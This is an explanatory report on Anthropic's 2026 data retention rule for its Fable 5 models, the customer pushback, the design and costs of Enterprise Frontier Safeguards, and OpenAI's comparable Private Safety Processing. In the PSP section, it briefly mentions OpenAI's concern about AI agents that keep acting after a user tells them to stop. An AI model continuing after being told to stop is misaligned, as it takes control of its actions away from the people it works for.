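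Companies that bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock probably had the most work to do. Anthropic had never received their prompts before Fable 5, so it was a new holder of their data. Companies that used Anthropic's own API under ZDR had always sent it their prompts, and only had to explain why it would now store them.

Rules about who may read confidential material were a separate obstacle. If lawyers let outsiders read their communications with clients, those communications can lose their legal privilege. A bank advising on an unannounced merger restricts the details to approved staff, because others could trade on them. Drug-safety reports, which record suspected side effects, can contain patients' medical details. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could read any of this material if an automated system flagged the conversation containing it, even by mistake.

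Anthropic said many customers told it that the person who checks a flag had to be one of their own employees, who already had the training and clearance. Help Net Security concluded that customers had objected to who did the review, not to review itself. That seems fair for the large companies Anthropic consulted, but it doesn't describe customers who didn't want an AI company to store their data at all.

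Customers could object to storage itself because a court can demand whatever a company has stored. In 2025, the court in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounted that OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never had their data. Anthropic promises to delete data after 30 days, except data that the law requires it to keep, so a similar order could force it to keep data longer.

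*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) went further, claiming that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That claim is too strong, because the law made the rule expensive to comply with but not impossible. The GDPR lets a company use a contractor to store personal data if it has a legal basis and a suitable contract, and keeps the data no longer than necessary. Thirty days of storage for security purposes could meet those conditions.

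Under the rule, regulated companies could still use Fable 5 for some work. A bank, for example, could use it for ordinary programming in a separate workspace. One of the customer endorsements that Anthropic published in September is consistent with this partial restriction. The speaker described regulated and highly sensitive areas of the firm, and said that the new safeguards allowed the use of AI in "parts of the business" where it had not been possible before.

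But it is hard to keep sensitive material out of a workspace when the model works as an agent. Willing pointed out that Fable 5.1 can browse the web, work through requests in the messaging app Slack and run projects for days with little oversight. Predicting which files an agent will open days into a project is much harder than deciding which transcripts to give a chatbot.

### Microsoft, the ARC Prize Foundation and other critics

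Microsoft reacted within a day. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed a report by The Verge on 10 June that the company was restricting its employees' use of the model. Microsoft had told staff that its legal teams were evaluating the new retention terms, and Reuters said the concerns centred on customer data and confidential information.

Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* also raised a commercial concern that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, a rival company might gain access to Microsoft's information during the investigation. Most hospitals and law firms don't compete with Anthropic, so Microsoft's reaction is an imperfect guide to theirs. Microsoft's restriction also had little time to make a difference, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer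 two days later, under the export control directive.

In June, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. This objection did not involve privacy regulation. Leaked questions make such a test much less useful, because a developer could train a model on them. Anthropic had promised not to train on the retained data, but the foundation's refusal suggests that it did not want the usefulness of its test to depend on that promise.

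On 11 June, PYMNTS reported that finance executives were also asking what happens to the data they put through AI systems, how long it is kept and what liabilities it creates. Liability matters even if nothing goes wrong, because a company has to estimate the cost of a leak before it signs a contract.

A sharper criticism came from a security blogger who otherwise found the case for retention quite ordinary. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published on 15 August, the blogger wrote that Anthropic was putting its own ability to detect attacks ahead of its customers' preference for zero retention, and expected "highly regulated entities" to start abandoning the company. The first report of a customer-held alternative came five days later.

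### Support from security chiefs

Some corporate security leaders supported the rule, and Anthropic published statements from them on its June help page. The first was from the data company Databricks, which said that Anthropic's new models help its customers build agents that reason over critical data more effectively. Anthropic chose which statements to print, as it did with the September endorsements, but a security chief might have had good reasons to want the rule.

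The main argument in Anthropic's risk report, as ai.rud.is summarised it, is that an attacker can use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or clients. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. This is a more direct claim that stored data helps detection than any in the misuse cases Anthropic has described in detail, but it lacks the details an outsider would need to check it.

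The blogger compared the rule to the logging that any security programme relies on. A security chief who already logs activity on the company's own network has little reason to reject logging just because the activity involves an AI model. Anthropic also argued in June that the data would help it identify and reduce false positives, so customers could expect its safeguards to block fewer harmless requests.

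Large companies told Anthropic that they wanted more help with monitoring. Many already monitor their employees for insider threats and wanted to extend this to AI agents. But they worried that Anthropic's automated systems might not meet their regulators' standards.

People may therefore have disagreed within companies as well as between them. At Microsoft, the lawyers caused the delay. At a bank, the security chief might welcome the monitoring while the compliance department explains that nobody at Anthropic has permission to see the data. Both can be right, but the bank can't use the model for work involving that data until the arrangement changes.

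### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic had expected customers to object. Its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers posed by its models, published on 14 August, called 30-day retention "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" who had come to expect zero retention. In the same passage, which Axios quoted, Anthropic said it thought the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. The company still considered retention essential.

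The future tense is odd, because Anthropic had announced the rule more than two months before it published this, and Microsoft had restricted Fable 5 the day after launch. Anthropic also wrote that it had "recently announced our plan" to require retention, as if the requirement had yet to begin. Most likely, it drafted the passage around June and didn't update it. The report only covers events up to mid-July anyway.

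In the passage, Anthropic predicted that the rule would have a cost, but did not say that any customer had left. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* treated this prediction as an acknowledgement of the cost. The passage still shows that Anthropic knowingly accepted a commercial risk for the sake of detection, which makes it harder to argue that the company had simply overlooked its customers' needs. It also shows that, before OpenAI made its announcement, Anthropic was already thinking about what competitors would do.

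### Explanations for the change

Anthropic says it changed the rule because it listened to customers. It consulted more than 100 of them, in industries from telecoms to the public sector, and said they included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. PYMNTS reported that Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers on the alternative. That averages fewer than ten hours per customer, so a few companies probably did much of the detailed work and the rest gave their opinions.

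Help Net Security reported that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an association of large financial institutions that Anthropic consulted, worked with the company for months. Scott DePasquale, who runs the association, said the members had defined what a systemically important bank would need before it could use the most capable models. They had to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what data automated review can access, and when, if ever, a person may look at it. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said the result was "exactly what we asked for", with the logs kept in storage that the bank manages and encrypted under its own keys.

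These statements make it very likely that customers shaped the design, but they are weaker evidence of why Anthropic wanted a new one. Help Net Security rightly described the participants as a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. A small company with the same objections had no obvious way to take part.

Competition from OpenAI may also explain the change. OpenAI previewed its own system on 19 August, and news of Anthropic's plan leaked the next day. The timing makes Anthropic's plan look like a hurried response, and Willing presented the change as following OpenAI's.

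OpenAI's preview didn't start Anthropic's project, because Anthropic could not have consulted eight large banks and 100 other customers overnight. But the preview could have affected when the public heard about the project. OpenAI had just promised to solve the main complaint of Anthropic's customers, which gave Anthropic an obvious reason to tell them it was working on the same thing. It's also possible that a reporter already following the story found a source willing to talk that day, without any plan on Anthropic's part.

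OpenAI may instead have heard about Anthropic's plan and hurried to announce first. By August, people at more than 100 companies knew something about the plan, and some of those companies were very likely OpenAI's customers too. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI did this, but the order of the two announcements can't show which company was reacting to the other.

The rule launched only 72 days before the leak, so if Anthropic began work after the launch, "for months" means a little over two months. Bloomberg's source said the work began before customers criticised the rule, and Microsoft's restriction became public on 10 June. Taken literally, that account means the work had started by the launch or almost immediately after it. Anthropic would have introduced the rule while already looking for a replacement. This is plausible if it thought the new models were too dangerous to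 release without retention and the replacement was not ready.

The third explanation is financial. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) attributed the change to pressure from the offering and suggested that investors might be watching "enterprise trust". It also reported that Anthropic had scrapped the 30-day rule, although the rule remained the default.

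A company has a reason to settle disputes with large customers when they provide most of its revenue, and a coming share sale gives it another. The offering might have made the matter more urgent, but even without it Anthropic would have had a reason to find an alternative. We can't tell from the timing alone how much urgency the offering added.

Anthropic's temporary waiver is better evidence of commercial pressure than any of these dates. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 under ZDR until the new system was ready, and Anthropic announced it only two and a half weeks after calling retention essential. If the company had only wanted to replace the rule with something equally safe, it could have kept the rule until the autumn. Instead, it gave up the stored record it had said it needed from those customers. Anthropic said the waiver was meant to make the transition smooth.

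More charitably, Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, given the limits on the waiver. But then retention was never essential for them, and Anthropic could have exempted them in June.

The three explanations largely overlap. Companies consult their largest customers because they want to keep them, and a rival's offer makes them easier to lose. Most likely, customers' practical difficulties led to the design, while competition and the need for revenue affected how fast Anthropic moved and what it conceded in the meantime. Knowing when the work began and whether Anthropic offered anyone a waiver before 19 August would test this. If it offered one before then, OpenAI's announcement can't have been the reason for the concession.

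### Evidence of commercial harm

There is little evidence that Anthropic lost business because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that "many businesses declined to use Fable 5" but gave no number and named only one example, the ARC Prize Foundation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi mentioned a "relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5" but gave no figure and did not attribute it to retention.

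A company that declined Fable 5 was also not necessarily a lost customer, because it could keep using Opus under its existing terms. Anthropic would then lose the difference between what the company spent on Opus and what it would have spent on Fable 5, which could be large or close to nothing.

Even at Microsoft, any fall in spending on Claude that summer could have come from the end of its employees' Claude Code licences, the restriction on Fable 5 or the weeks before 1 July when nobody could use the model. Microsoft had separately announced that it would end the licences on 30 June, a decision that Windows Central described as not directly related to the retention rule.

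Customers had other complaints about Fable 5 besides retention. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it was responding to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", as Willing noted. Some customers may have stayed away from Fable 5 because it cost too much or because its safeguards blocked harmless work. Customers also had access to it for only about seven and a half weeks between its launch and the leak, a short time for a large company to approve a new model even when nobody objects to the terms.

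The September endorsements suggest that the rule had held back some use. One speaker could now bring AI into new parts of the firm, and a company that runs critical infrastructure said that keeping data in its own account was as important as the model's capability and that the new system had "settled it". Anthropic was therefore probably missing out on some sales, but the endorsements don't show how much.

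Total revenue would not show the size of retention's effect, because it also depends on price, competition and the supply of computing power. A better test would compare organisations that had ZDR with similar ones that didn't. Both groups faced the same prices and safeguards, but the June rule changed the terms only for the first. If ZDR organisations adopted Fable 5 much more slowly over the summer and then caught up after the September waiver, retention would be the likely cause. Anthropic has the usage records to make this comparison.

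## How does Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work?

Anthropic described only the basic design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) when it announced it in September. It settled some of the details with the public beta in November, including what an alert contains and who runs the monitoring on each cloud.

### One conversation, from request to alert

Suppose an insurance company uses EFS on Anthropic's own API and keeps its data in Amazon's storage service, S3. One of its programmers asks Fable 5.2 why a claims database is slow.

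The request goes to Anthropic's servers, as it would without EFS. Claude has to read the request to answer it, whatever the storage or encryption settings. Pogorelec describes EFS as an extra layer of monitoring, so the classifiers that check requests one at a time also keep working.

Claude's answer goes back to the programmer, and the prompt and answer go to the insurer's storage. Anthropic calls the stored material Sealed Safety Data, where "sealed" presumably means encrypted. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. It must therefore hold the text at least briefly beforehand, but Pogorelec does not say for how long. A few seconds would hardly differ from Legacy ZDR, but several hours would matter to a company worried about break-ins or court orders.

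The transfer could also fail, such as when an administrator changes the storage permissions by mistake. Anthropic could hold the text until the storage worked again, but it would then be storing customer data after all. It could discard the text, which would leave a gap in the record. Or it could stop answering the insurer's requests, which would avoid both problems but interrupt the insurer's work. Neither the September announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta explains which of these happens.

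Automated systems then analyse the stored conversations together. Anthropic said the systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. For example, a question about a slow database would not attract attention. But if someone using the same API key spent the next week asking Claude, in separate conversations, to list the database's administrators, write a script that copies its tables and erase the access logs, the system could flag the pattern and create an alert, called a Safety Case.

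The insurer's security team can collect the Safety Case from its cloud storage or through an API. Pogorelec adds that the team can feed the Safety Case into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers alerts from across a company's network. The team can then check the alert against facts Anthropic doesn't have, such as whether the programmer was on holiday when the requests came in.

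A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. The alert must identify them somehow, perhaps by request number or time. Because the alert omits their text, the insurer can pass it to an outside security contractor without revealing anyone's insurance claim. The alert may still be sensitive, since an insurer would want to keep a possible theft of claims records private.

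The insurer's staff read the flagged conversations and decide what to do. They then report back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). In its September announcement, Anthropic did not mention this step and wrote only that the customer's "people take it from there". The report need not include any of the conversation, but Anthropic still learns something about what the customer found.

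An older Anthropic rule lets the company keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and Anthropic doesn't exempt EFS from it. If that rule applies, Anthropic could keep a copy of a single request that a classifier flags as it arrives. That would contradict the assurance that only the customer keeps a copy.

### Where the monitoring software runs

The Wells Fargo endorsement in the September announcement suggests that Anthropic runs the automated systems itself. It describes the bank as keeping custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Douglas's phrase from August, "automated systems we provide to you", could also mean software that customers install and run themselves.

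The Wells Fargo description is probably right for customers who use Anthropic's own platform. Pogorelec reports that Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock and Google does so on the version of Claude it manages, which implies that Anthropic operates them elsewhere. But Anthropic could run the software either on its own servers, fetching conversations from the customer's storage, or inside the customer's cloud account.

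Anthropic warned customers that their cloud provider would bill them for storage, reads, writes and egress, which is the transfer of data out of the provider's network or one of its regions. Software running next to the data would cause little egress, so Anthropic seems to expect some data to leave, most likely because its own servers fetch conversations for analysis. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a customer would also pay for egress when downloading its own logs.

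If this is right, the text passes through Anthropic's servers twice, once when Claude answers and again when the monitoring software reads it. Customers can check this in their storage audit logs, which should record each time the software reads a file and where the request came from.

To compare today's conversation with one from last Tuesday, the software must either reread Tuesday's or have kept notes on it, such as a score or a summary. Those notes could be kept in the customer's storage or by Anthropic. Anthropic kept classifier results for ZDR customers before EFS, so it may well keep something similar here. A score reveals much less than a transcript, but a summary could reveal nearly as much.

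### How the software reads encrypted data

Customers can encrypt the stored conversations with their own keys, but the monitoring software must still be able to read the conversations. Cloud companies usually handle this with a key management service. The customer creates a key in the service and writes a policy that lists which people and programs may use it. To open a file, a program sends the service a request to unlock it. The service checks the policy, unlocks the file if the program is on the list, and records the request.

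Each file usually has its own data key, and the customer's main key encrypts that data key. The service decrypts the data key and gives it to the program, which uses it to decrypt the file. The main key never leaves the service. This design, called envelope encryption, lets a customer cut off access to millions of files by changing one policy.

The announcement does not describe the mechanism, but Anthropic promised customers their own keys, access policies and audit logs, so EFS probably works this way. Whatever the mechanism, the monitoring software gets readable text. The customer's key keeps people out and blocks any program the customer hasn't approved.

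The customer can also use the key to switch the monitoring off. If the insurer removed the software's permission to use the key, the conversations would stay in the insurer's storage, but the software could no longer analyse them. Anthropic would presumably then block the insurer's access to Covered Models, because the monitoring is the condition for using them without ordinary retention, but the announcement contains no rule about this. A workable rule would need a grace period, because companies routinely replace keys and sometimes make mistakes when they do.

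### The length of the window

The phrase "30 days" could refer to how long the customer must store its conversations or to how far back the monitoring looks. A bank, for example, might store conversations for seven years to satisfy a regulator while the software analyses only the last 30 days. But the software can't analyse the last 30 days of conversations if the customer deletes them after seven days.

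Anthropic's announcement did not say how long its rolling window is. The oldest conversations drop out of this window as new ones come in. Press accounts disagreed about the 30 days, but both could be right if the customer chooses how long to store the data, as The Stack reported, and Anthropic chooses how much of it to analyse.

Anthropic's later documentation doesn't settle whether the 30-day retention requirement applies to EFS customers. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that Covered Models require 30-day retention unless Anthropic has authorised something else, and gives EFS as an example. Read literally, this exempts EFS customers. But Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the requirement applies "wherever Covered Models are offered", and EFS customers use Covered Models.

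There is very likely a minimum retention period, because a customer that deleted its conversations every night would leave too little to compare over time. Thirty days is a reasonable guess, since Anthropic already applies it to everyone else, but a company planning its storage should get the number in writing.

### Choosing only some of the controls

EFS has three controls that customers opt in to separately: storage in the customer's own account, encryption with the customer's own keys, and fully automated review, in which no Anthropic employee reads flagged conversations. The table shows how the main combinations appear to work on Anthropic's own platform.

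| Controls chosen | Who stores the conversations | Who controls the key | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anthropic | Anthropic | Automated systems and approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Own keys | Anthropic | Customer | Automated systems and approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Automated review | Anthropic | Anthropic | Automated systems |
| Own storage and automated review | Customer | The cloud provider, by default | Automated systems and the customer's staff |
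| All three | Customer | Customer | Automated systems and the customer's staff |

The "own keys" row comes from the help page about Covered Models, where Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own keys and access logs in addition to ordinary 30-day retention. A company that chooses only this control can cut off access to the data and see who has used it. But Anthropic's reviewers can still open a flagged conversation, so the control isn't enough for a bank or law firm whose rules forbid outsiders to read the material.

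A customer can apparently also turn off human review, leaving only automated review, while Anthropic continues to store the data. The developer documentation lists restrictions that apply "under EFS ZDR or with Anthropic Human Review off", where "EFS ZDR" is Anthropic's name for the version in which the customer holds the data. If Anthropic stores the data and human review is off, the customer receives alerts without any text, and its staff can investigate them only if the customer has kept its own logs of what it sent to Claude.

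The table leaves out the option of customers storing their own data without automated review. The September announcement seems to allow this, and it might suit a company that would let Anthropic's experts look at alerts but didn't want Anthropic to hold the data. But Anthropic's employees can't review conversations in the beta, so customers who store their own data currently seem to get automated review as well. Keys remain optional, since Anthropic's documentation describes a restriction that affects EFS ZDR customers only if they add a key.

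### Differences between the clouds

Anthropic wrote in September that the controls were designed to work the same way on every platform. Customers may see the same settings across platforms, but different companies run the monitoring.

| Platform | Who runs the monitoring | Path of the stored data | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | From Anthropic to the customer's cloud storage | Beta |
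| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | From Anthropic to the customer's cloud storage | Beta |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Probably Anthropic | Probably from Anthropic to the customer's cloud storage | Probably in the beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Stays within Amazon's cloud | Beta |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Stays within Google's cloud | Beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not announced | Not announced | "Coming soon" |

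The entries for the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud are uncertain because Pogorelec lists "Claude on Google Cloud" as a single platform. Anthropic is the data processor for that version, so Google probably doesn't run the monitoring there.

On Bedrock, EFS changes Amazon's role more than Anthropic's, because Anthropic had already stopped receiving Bedrock conversations. The customer stores the conversations instead of Amazon, so Amazon's employees can no longer review them. A retailer that already keeps all its files with Amazon may not think this is worth the trouble, but a law firm worried about who reads its clients' documents probably would.

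Google's customers also gain control of the encryption, which they don't have over Google's ordinary logs.

Foundry customers are in the worst position. Anthropic is their data processor, so they have as much reason to want their own storage as customers who buy directly from Anthropic, but the option was not yet available to them when the beta opened.

Anthropic's September list also included Claude Code and the Claude Enterprise subscription, but Pogorelec mentions neither among the platforms in the beta. Claude Code can run through the API, where it follows the settings of its workspace, so programmers who use it that way are probably covered. Coverage is less certain for employees who use the Claude chat app through an Enterprise subscription, since Anthropic already keeps their conversations.

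### Eligibility and setup

The beta is public, but companies have to apply to join by filling in a form. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes the form as a way to confirm that the organisation is eligible, and completing it "does not guarantee" access. Anthropic is admitting customers in phases.

Neither the form's introduction nor the September announcement gives eligibility criteria. Anthropic has always approved ZDR customers individually, so it probably considers similar things here, such as what the company does and whether it has staff who can handle alerts. An existing ZDR customer may not need to apply. Anthropic says on its Covered Models help page that some organisations with ZDR will receive notice that they can use Fable without ordinary retention.

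Companies that sell software built on Claude could use EFS to hold their own customers' data. For example, a hypothetical company that sells a contract-review tool to 300 law firms could store the firms' conversations in the cloud account where it already keeps their documents. It would not have to name Anthropic to the firms as a new holder of their data. It would also receive the alerts, including any about the firms' employees. Anthropic said it was working to support third-party products whose customers are eligible for EFS, which suggests that it will sometimes also consider who uses a tool when deciding eligibility.

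A customer can apply EFS to a single workspace; the developer documentation refers to "a workspace on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards". A bank, for example, could use EFS for loan documents and keep ordinary 30-day retention for its programmers. Anthropic notes that EFS ZDR applies only once the setup takes effect, so an administrator should confirm that it has before anyone sends sensitive material.

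### Features that stop working

Anthropic promised that none of the controls would change the model's behaviour, API prices or rate limits, but the controls do affect which parts of the API a customer can use. The table gives the restrictions for EFS ZDR on Anthropic's own API. Restrictions may differ on other platforms, which Anthropic's list doesn't cover.

| Feature | What it does | Under EFS ZDR |
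|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Accepts a large set of requests and returns the answers later | The API refuses new batches |
| Claude Managed Agents | Runs long agent tasks on Anthropic's service | Anthropic doesn't run sessions |
| Structured outputs | Forces answers into a fixed format that other software can read | Off for Covered Models if the customer uses its own key |
| Message threads | Holds a conversation in memory so that the customer needn't resend it | The API blocks some requests |
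| Files API | Stores uploaded files for reuse | Works, but Anthropic stores the files |
| Code execution | Runs code that Claude writes, in Anthropic's containers | Works, but Anthropic can keep container data for up to 30 days |

Batch processing and Managed Agents both depend on Anthropic storing data. A batch must be stored until Claude processes it, and Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days. Both features also stop working if a customer turns off human review without moving its storage, perhaps because Anthropic hasn't yet found a way to keep its reviewers out of the data these features store.

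Losing batch requests under EFS raises a customer's costs, even though EFS left every price unchanged. Anthropic has long sold batch requests at half the normal price because it can process them when its servers are less busy. For example, an insurer that spends $20,000 a month summarising old claims in overnight batches would pay $40,000 to send the same requests in the ordinary way. It could avoid this by keeping the batch work in a separate workspace outside EFS, but then Anthropic would store those claims.

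Anthropic turns off structured outputs, which make Claude answer in a set format, when a customer adds its own encryption key. This matters to companies that connect Claude to other programs. An insurer's payment system, for example, might need every answer as a claim number, an amount and a date, in that order. To enforce the format, Anthropic converts the customer's description of it, called a schema, into rules for Claude's output, and caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use. This cache is separate from the conversation, and it may not be possible to encrypt it with the customer's key, which would explain the restriction. The restriction also affects strict tool use, in which Claude must match an exact format when it calls another program. The insurer could still ask for the format in its prompt and check each answer with its own software, but some answers would not match.

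Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block most features that EFS doesn't cover. The features that keep working pose a greater privacy risk than those that are blocked. For example, a programmer who uploads a claims file through the Files API gets no error message, and Anthropic stores the file until someone deletes it or it expires. The same applies to the MCP connector, which links Claude to outside services, and to Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks.

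Newer versions of Claude's web search and web fetch tools use code execution to filter their results, so Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't cover them by default. A developer can turn the filtering off with one setting. Otherwise, a company could move all its conversations into its own storage and still leave search data in Anthropic's containers.

Much of the API is unaffected. Customers can still send ordinary requests, include PDFs, cache repeated prompts and let Claude operate a computer. Screenshots from computer use stay in the customer's environment unless the customer's software sends them to Claude. A company can therefore build agents on EFS if it runs them itself instead of using Anthropic's service.

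### What the storage costs

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider. For text alone, the storage is cheap. Suppose a large company processes 2 billion tokens a day, a token being a piece of text about as long as a short word. At about 4 bytes each:

2 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 8 GB a day

8 GB × 30 days = 240 GB

After the first month the total stays at 240 GB, because the company deletes a day's data for each day it adds. For years, Amazon's list price for standard S3 storage in its main American region was 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. Storing 240 GB would cost $5.52 a month at that rate, or about $11 if prices have doubled since. Keeping everything for seven years would eventually take 20,440 GB and cost about $470 a month at the old rate. By comparison, using Claude to process 2 billion tokens a day would cost $60,000 a month even at $1 per million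 tokens.

The estimate of 4 bytes per token works for English text but not for images. A screenshot might count as 1,500 tokens and take up a megabyte, which is nearly 700 bytes per token. If 1% of the company's tokens came from such screenshots, they would add about 13 GB a day, more than all the text.

The 8 GB figure is right if the company counts every token it sends and EFS stores every request in full. An agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with each request. If a conversation has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished text is 100,000 tokens long, but the software has sent about 2.5 million. If EFS stores each piece of text only once, the company will need far less space.

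The $5.52 leaves out the other charges that Anthropic mentioned, which could easily be larger. Some rough estimates, again using Amazon's long-standing list prices and ignoring free allowances:

- **Writes:** If the average request is 20,000 tokens, the company makes 100,000 requests a day, or 3 million a month. Saving each as a separate file at half a cent per thousand costs $15.
- **Egress, reading once:** If Anthropic's servers fetch every conversation once from outside Amazon's network, at 9 cents per gigabyte, 240 GB costs $21.60 a month.
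- **Egress, rereading daily:** If the software reads the whole 30-day window again every day, it fetches 7,200 GB a month, which costs $648.

The highest of these figures is 30 times the one before it only because the software reads everything again instead of keeping notes. Customers on Bedrock and Google's own version should mostly avoid egress charges because their data stays within one provider's cloud. All customers may also pay small fees for using keys and keeping audit logs.

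None of these amounts would deter a company that spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on Claude. Labour is likely to cost more because customers must now staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security noted. If an analyst costs $75 an hour, a five-minute review of one alert costs $6.25, which is more than it costs to store all the text for a month.

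## How does OpenAI's Private Safety Processing compare?

Businesses that use OpenAI's rival system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), also investigate their own alerts. OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August 2026, the day before Anthropic's plan leaked, as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on more capable models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) repeats the company's promise to approved API customers that it does not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them.

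OpenAI gave much the same reason as Anthropic for wanting to look at several interactions together. It mentioned attackers who coordinate across accounts and agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop. PSP would look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow signal that indicates the type of activity. The text would stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

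### Two harmless-looking questions

At a press briefing, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may reveal an attempted cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

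*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a September blog post by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's setup guide in enough detail to work through the example. Suppose the person works at a bank with ZDR. A classifier checks the first question as it arrives. If the classifier refers it for further analysis, PSP encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the bank's own storage. The bank must keep them for 30 days, after which they expire. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.

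The second question goes through the same steps a few days later. The software can then presumably read the two records together and raise an alert. The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

This works only if PSP saved both questions. According to Convective, PSP stores an interaction when a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it, so most harmless conversations probably never reach the bank's storage. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the same approach for the version of PSP in which OpenAI stores the data itself and may keep "flagged content and a sample of requests". Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) appears to store every conversation, which is probably the biggest technical difference between the two systems.

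Some invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose PSP samples 10% of requests at random, and neither of the two questions looks suspicious enough for a referral. The chance that it saves both is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Sampling works better against a long campaign. If the attacker sends 40 such requests, PSP saves four on average, and the chance that it saves at least two is about 92%. But the saved requests may not include the two that reveal the plan. PSP could also sample users instead of requests and save everything a selected user sends. It would then have a 10% chance of saving both of those requests, but would have no sampled text from the other 90% of users.

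The classifier probably matters more than the sample. OpenAI can refer even faintly suspicious requests, because a mistaken referral creates a stored record but doesn't block anyone's work. A question about a weakness in a particular company's software might well meet that standard, while one about remote access might not, since office workers ask about it all the time. OpenAI could lower the standard until PSP caught both, but PSP would then store much more ordinary text, and its privacy advantage over EFS would shrink.

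That advantage matters to a customer worried about break-ins. If a bank stores only a small share of its conversations, intruders could steal fewer of them than if it stored them all. But the referred conversations may include some of the bank's most sensitive ones, such as its security team's questions about flaws in its systems.

### How the software opens the records

Convective reports that when a customer turns on its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. This suggests that PSP uses two keys and that the customer's key is optional, as it is in EFS. With the customer's key on, OpenAI's software would need the customer's permission to open each record, and the customer could probably log or refuse those requests. Without it, any software that can reach the bank's storage may be able to decrypt records with OpenAI's key alone.

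A key controls which software can open a record, but not what the software does with the text afterwards. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, Private Stack, discusses using confidential computing and remote attestation to run safety checks without routine human access. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrators can't inspect. With remote attestation, the processor sends a signed statement that identifies the program it is running. A customer's key service could check that statement and unlock records only for an approved program.

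The talk doesn't describe PSP, so it is weak evidence that PSP uses these methods. Tetali also lists software updates among the difficulties. An update changes the program, so the customer has to decide whether to trust the new version. A company that keeps learning about new attacks will want to update its monitoring often.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considered the design workable and thought the hard part would be verifying it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) also quoted his point that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In PSP, that information consists of the stored records, OpenAI's index and possibly its classifier results. ZDR removes customers' prompts and responses from OpenAI's monitoring logs, but OpenAI does not list classifier results, which the logs can also contain, among the things ZDR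 removes.

### From preview to rollout

OpenAI had promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It began rolling PSP out to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI also published the white paper, though perhaps not in September. By late November, it was referring developers to the paper's Appendix A.

PSP's early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 over Anthropic's retention terms, but Databricks had given Anthropic a supportive statement for the page that set out those terms. Companies that tested PSP therefore weren't necessarily protesting against Anthropic.

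By late November, OpenAI offered PSP in two forms. Under "ZDR with PSP", the customer sets up its own storage and meets further technical requirements. Under "Private Retention with PSP", OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI previously called the second form "Eyes Off", which suggests it was partly a new name for an existing arrangement.

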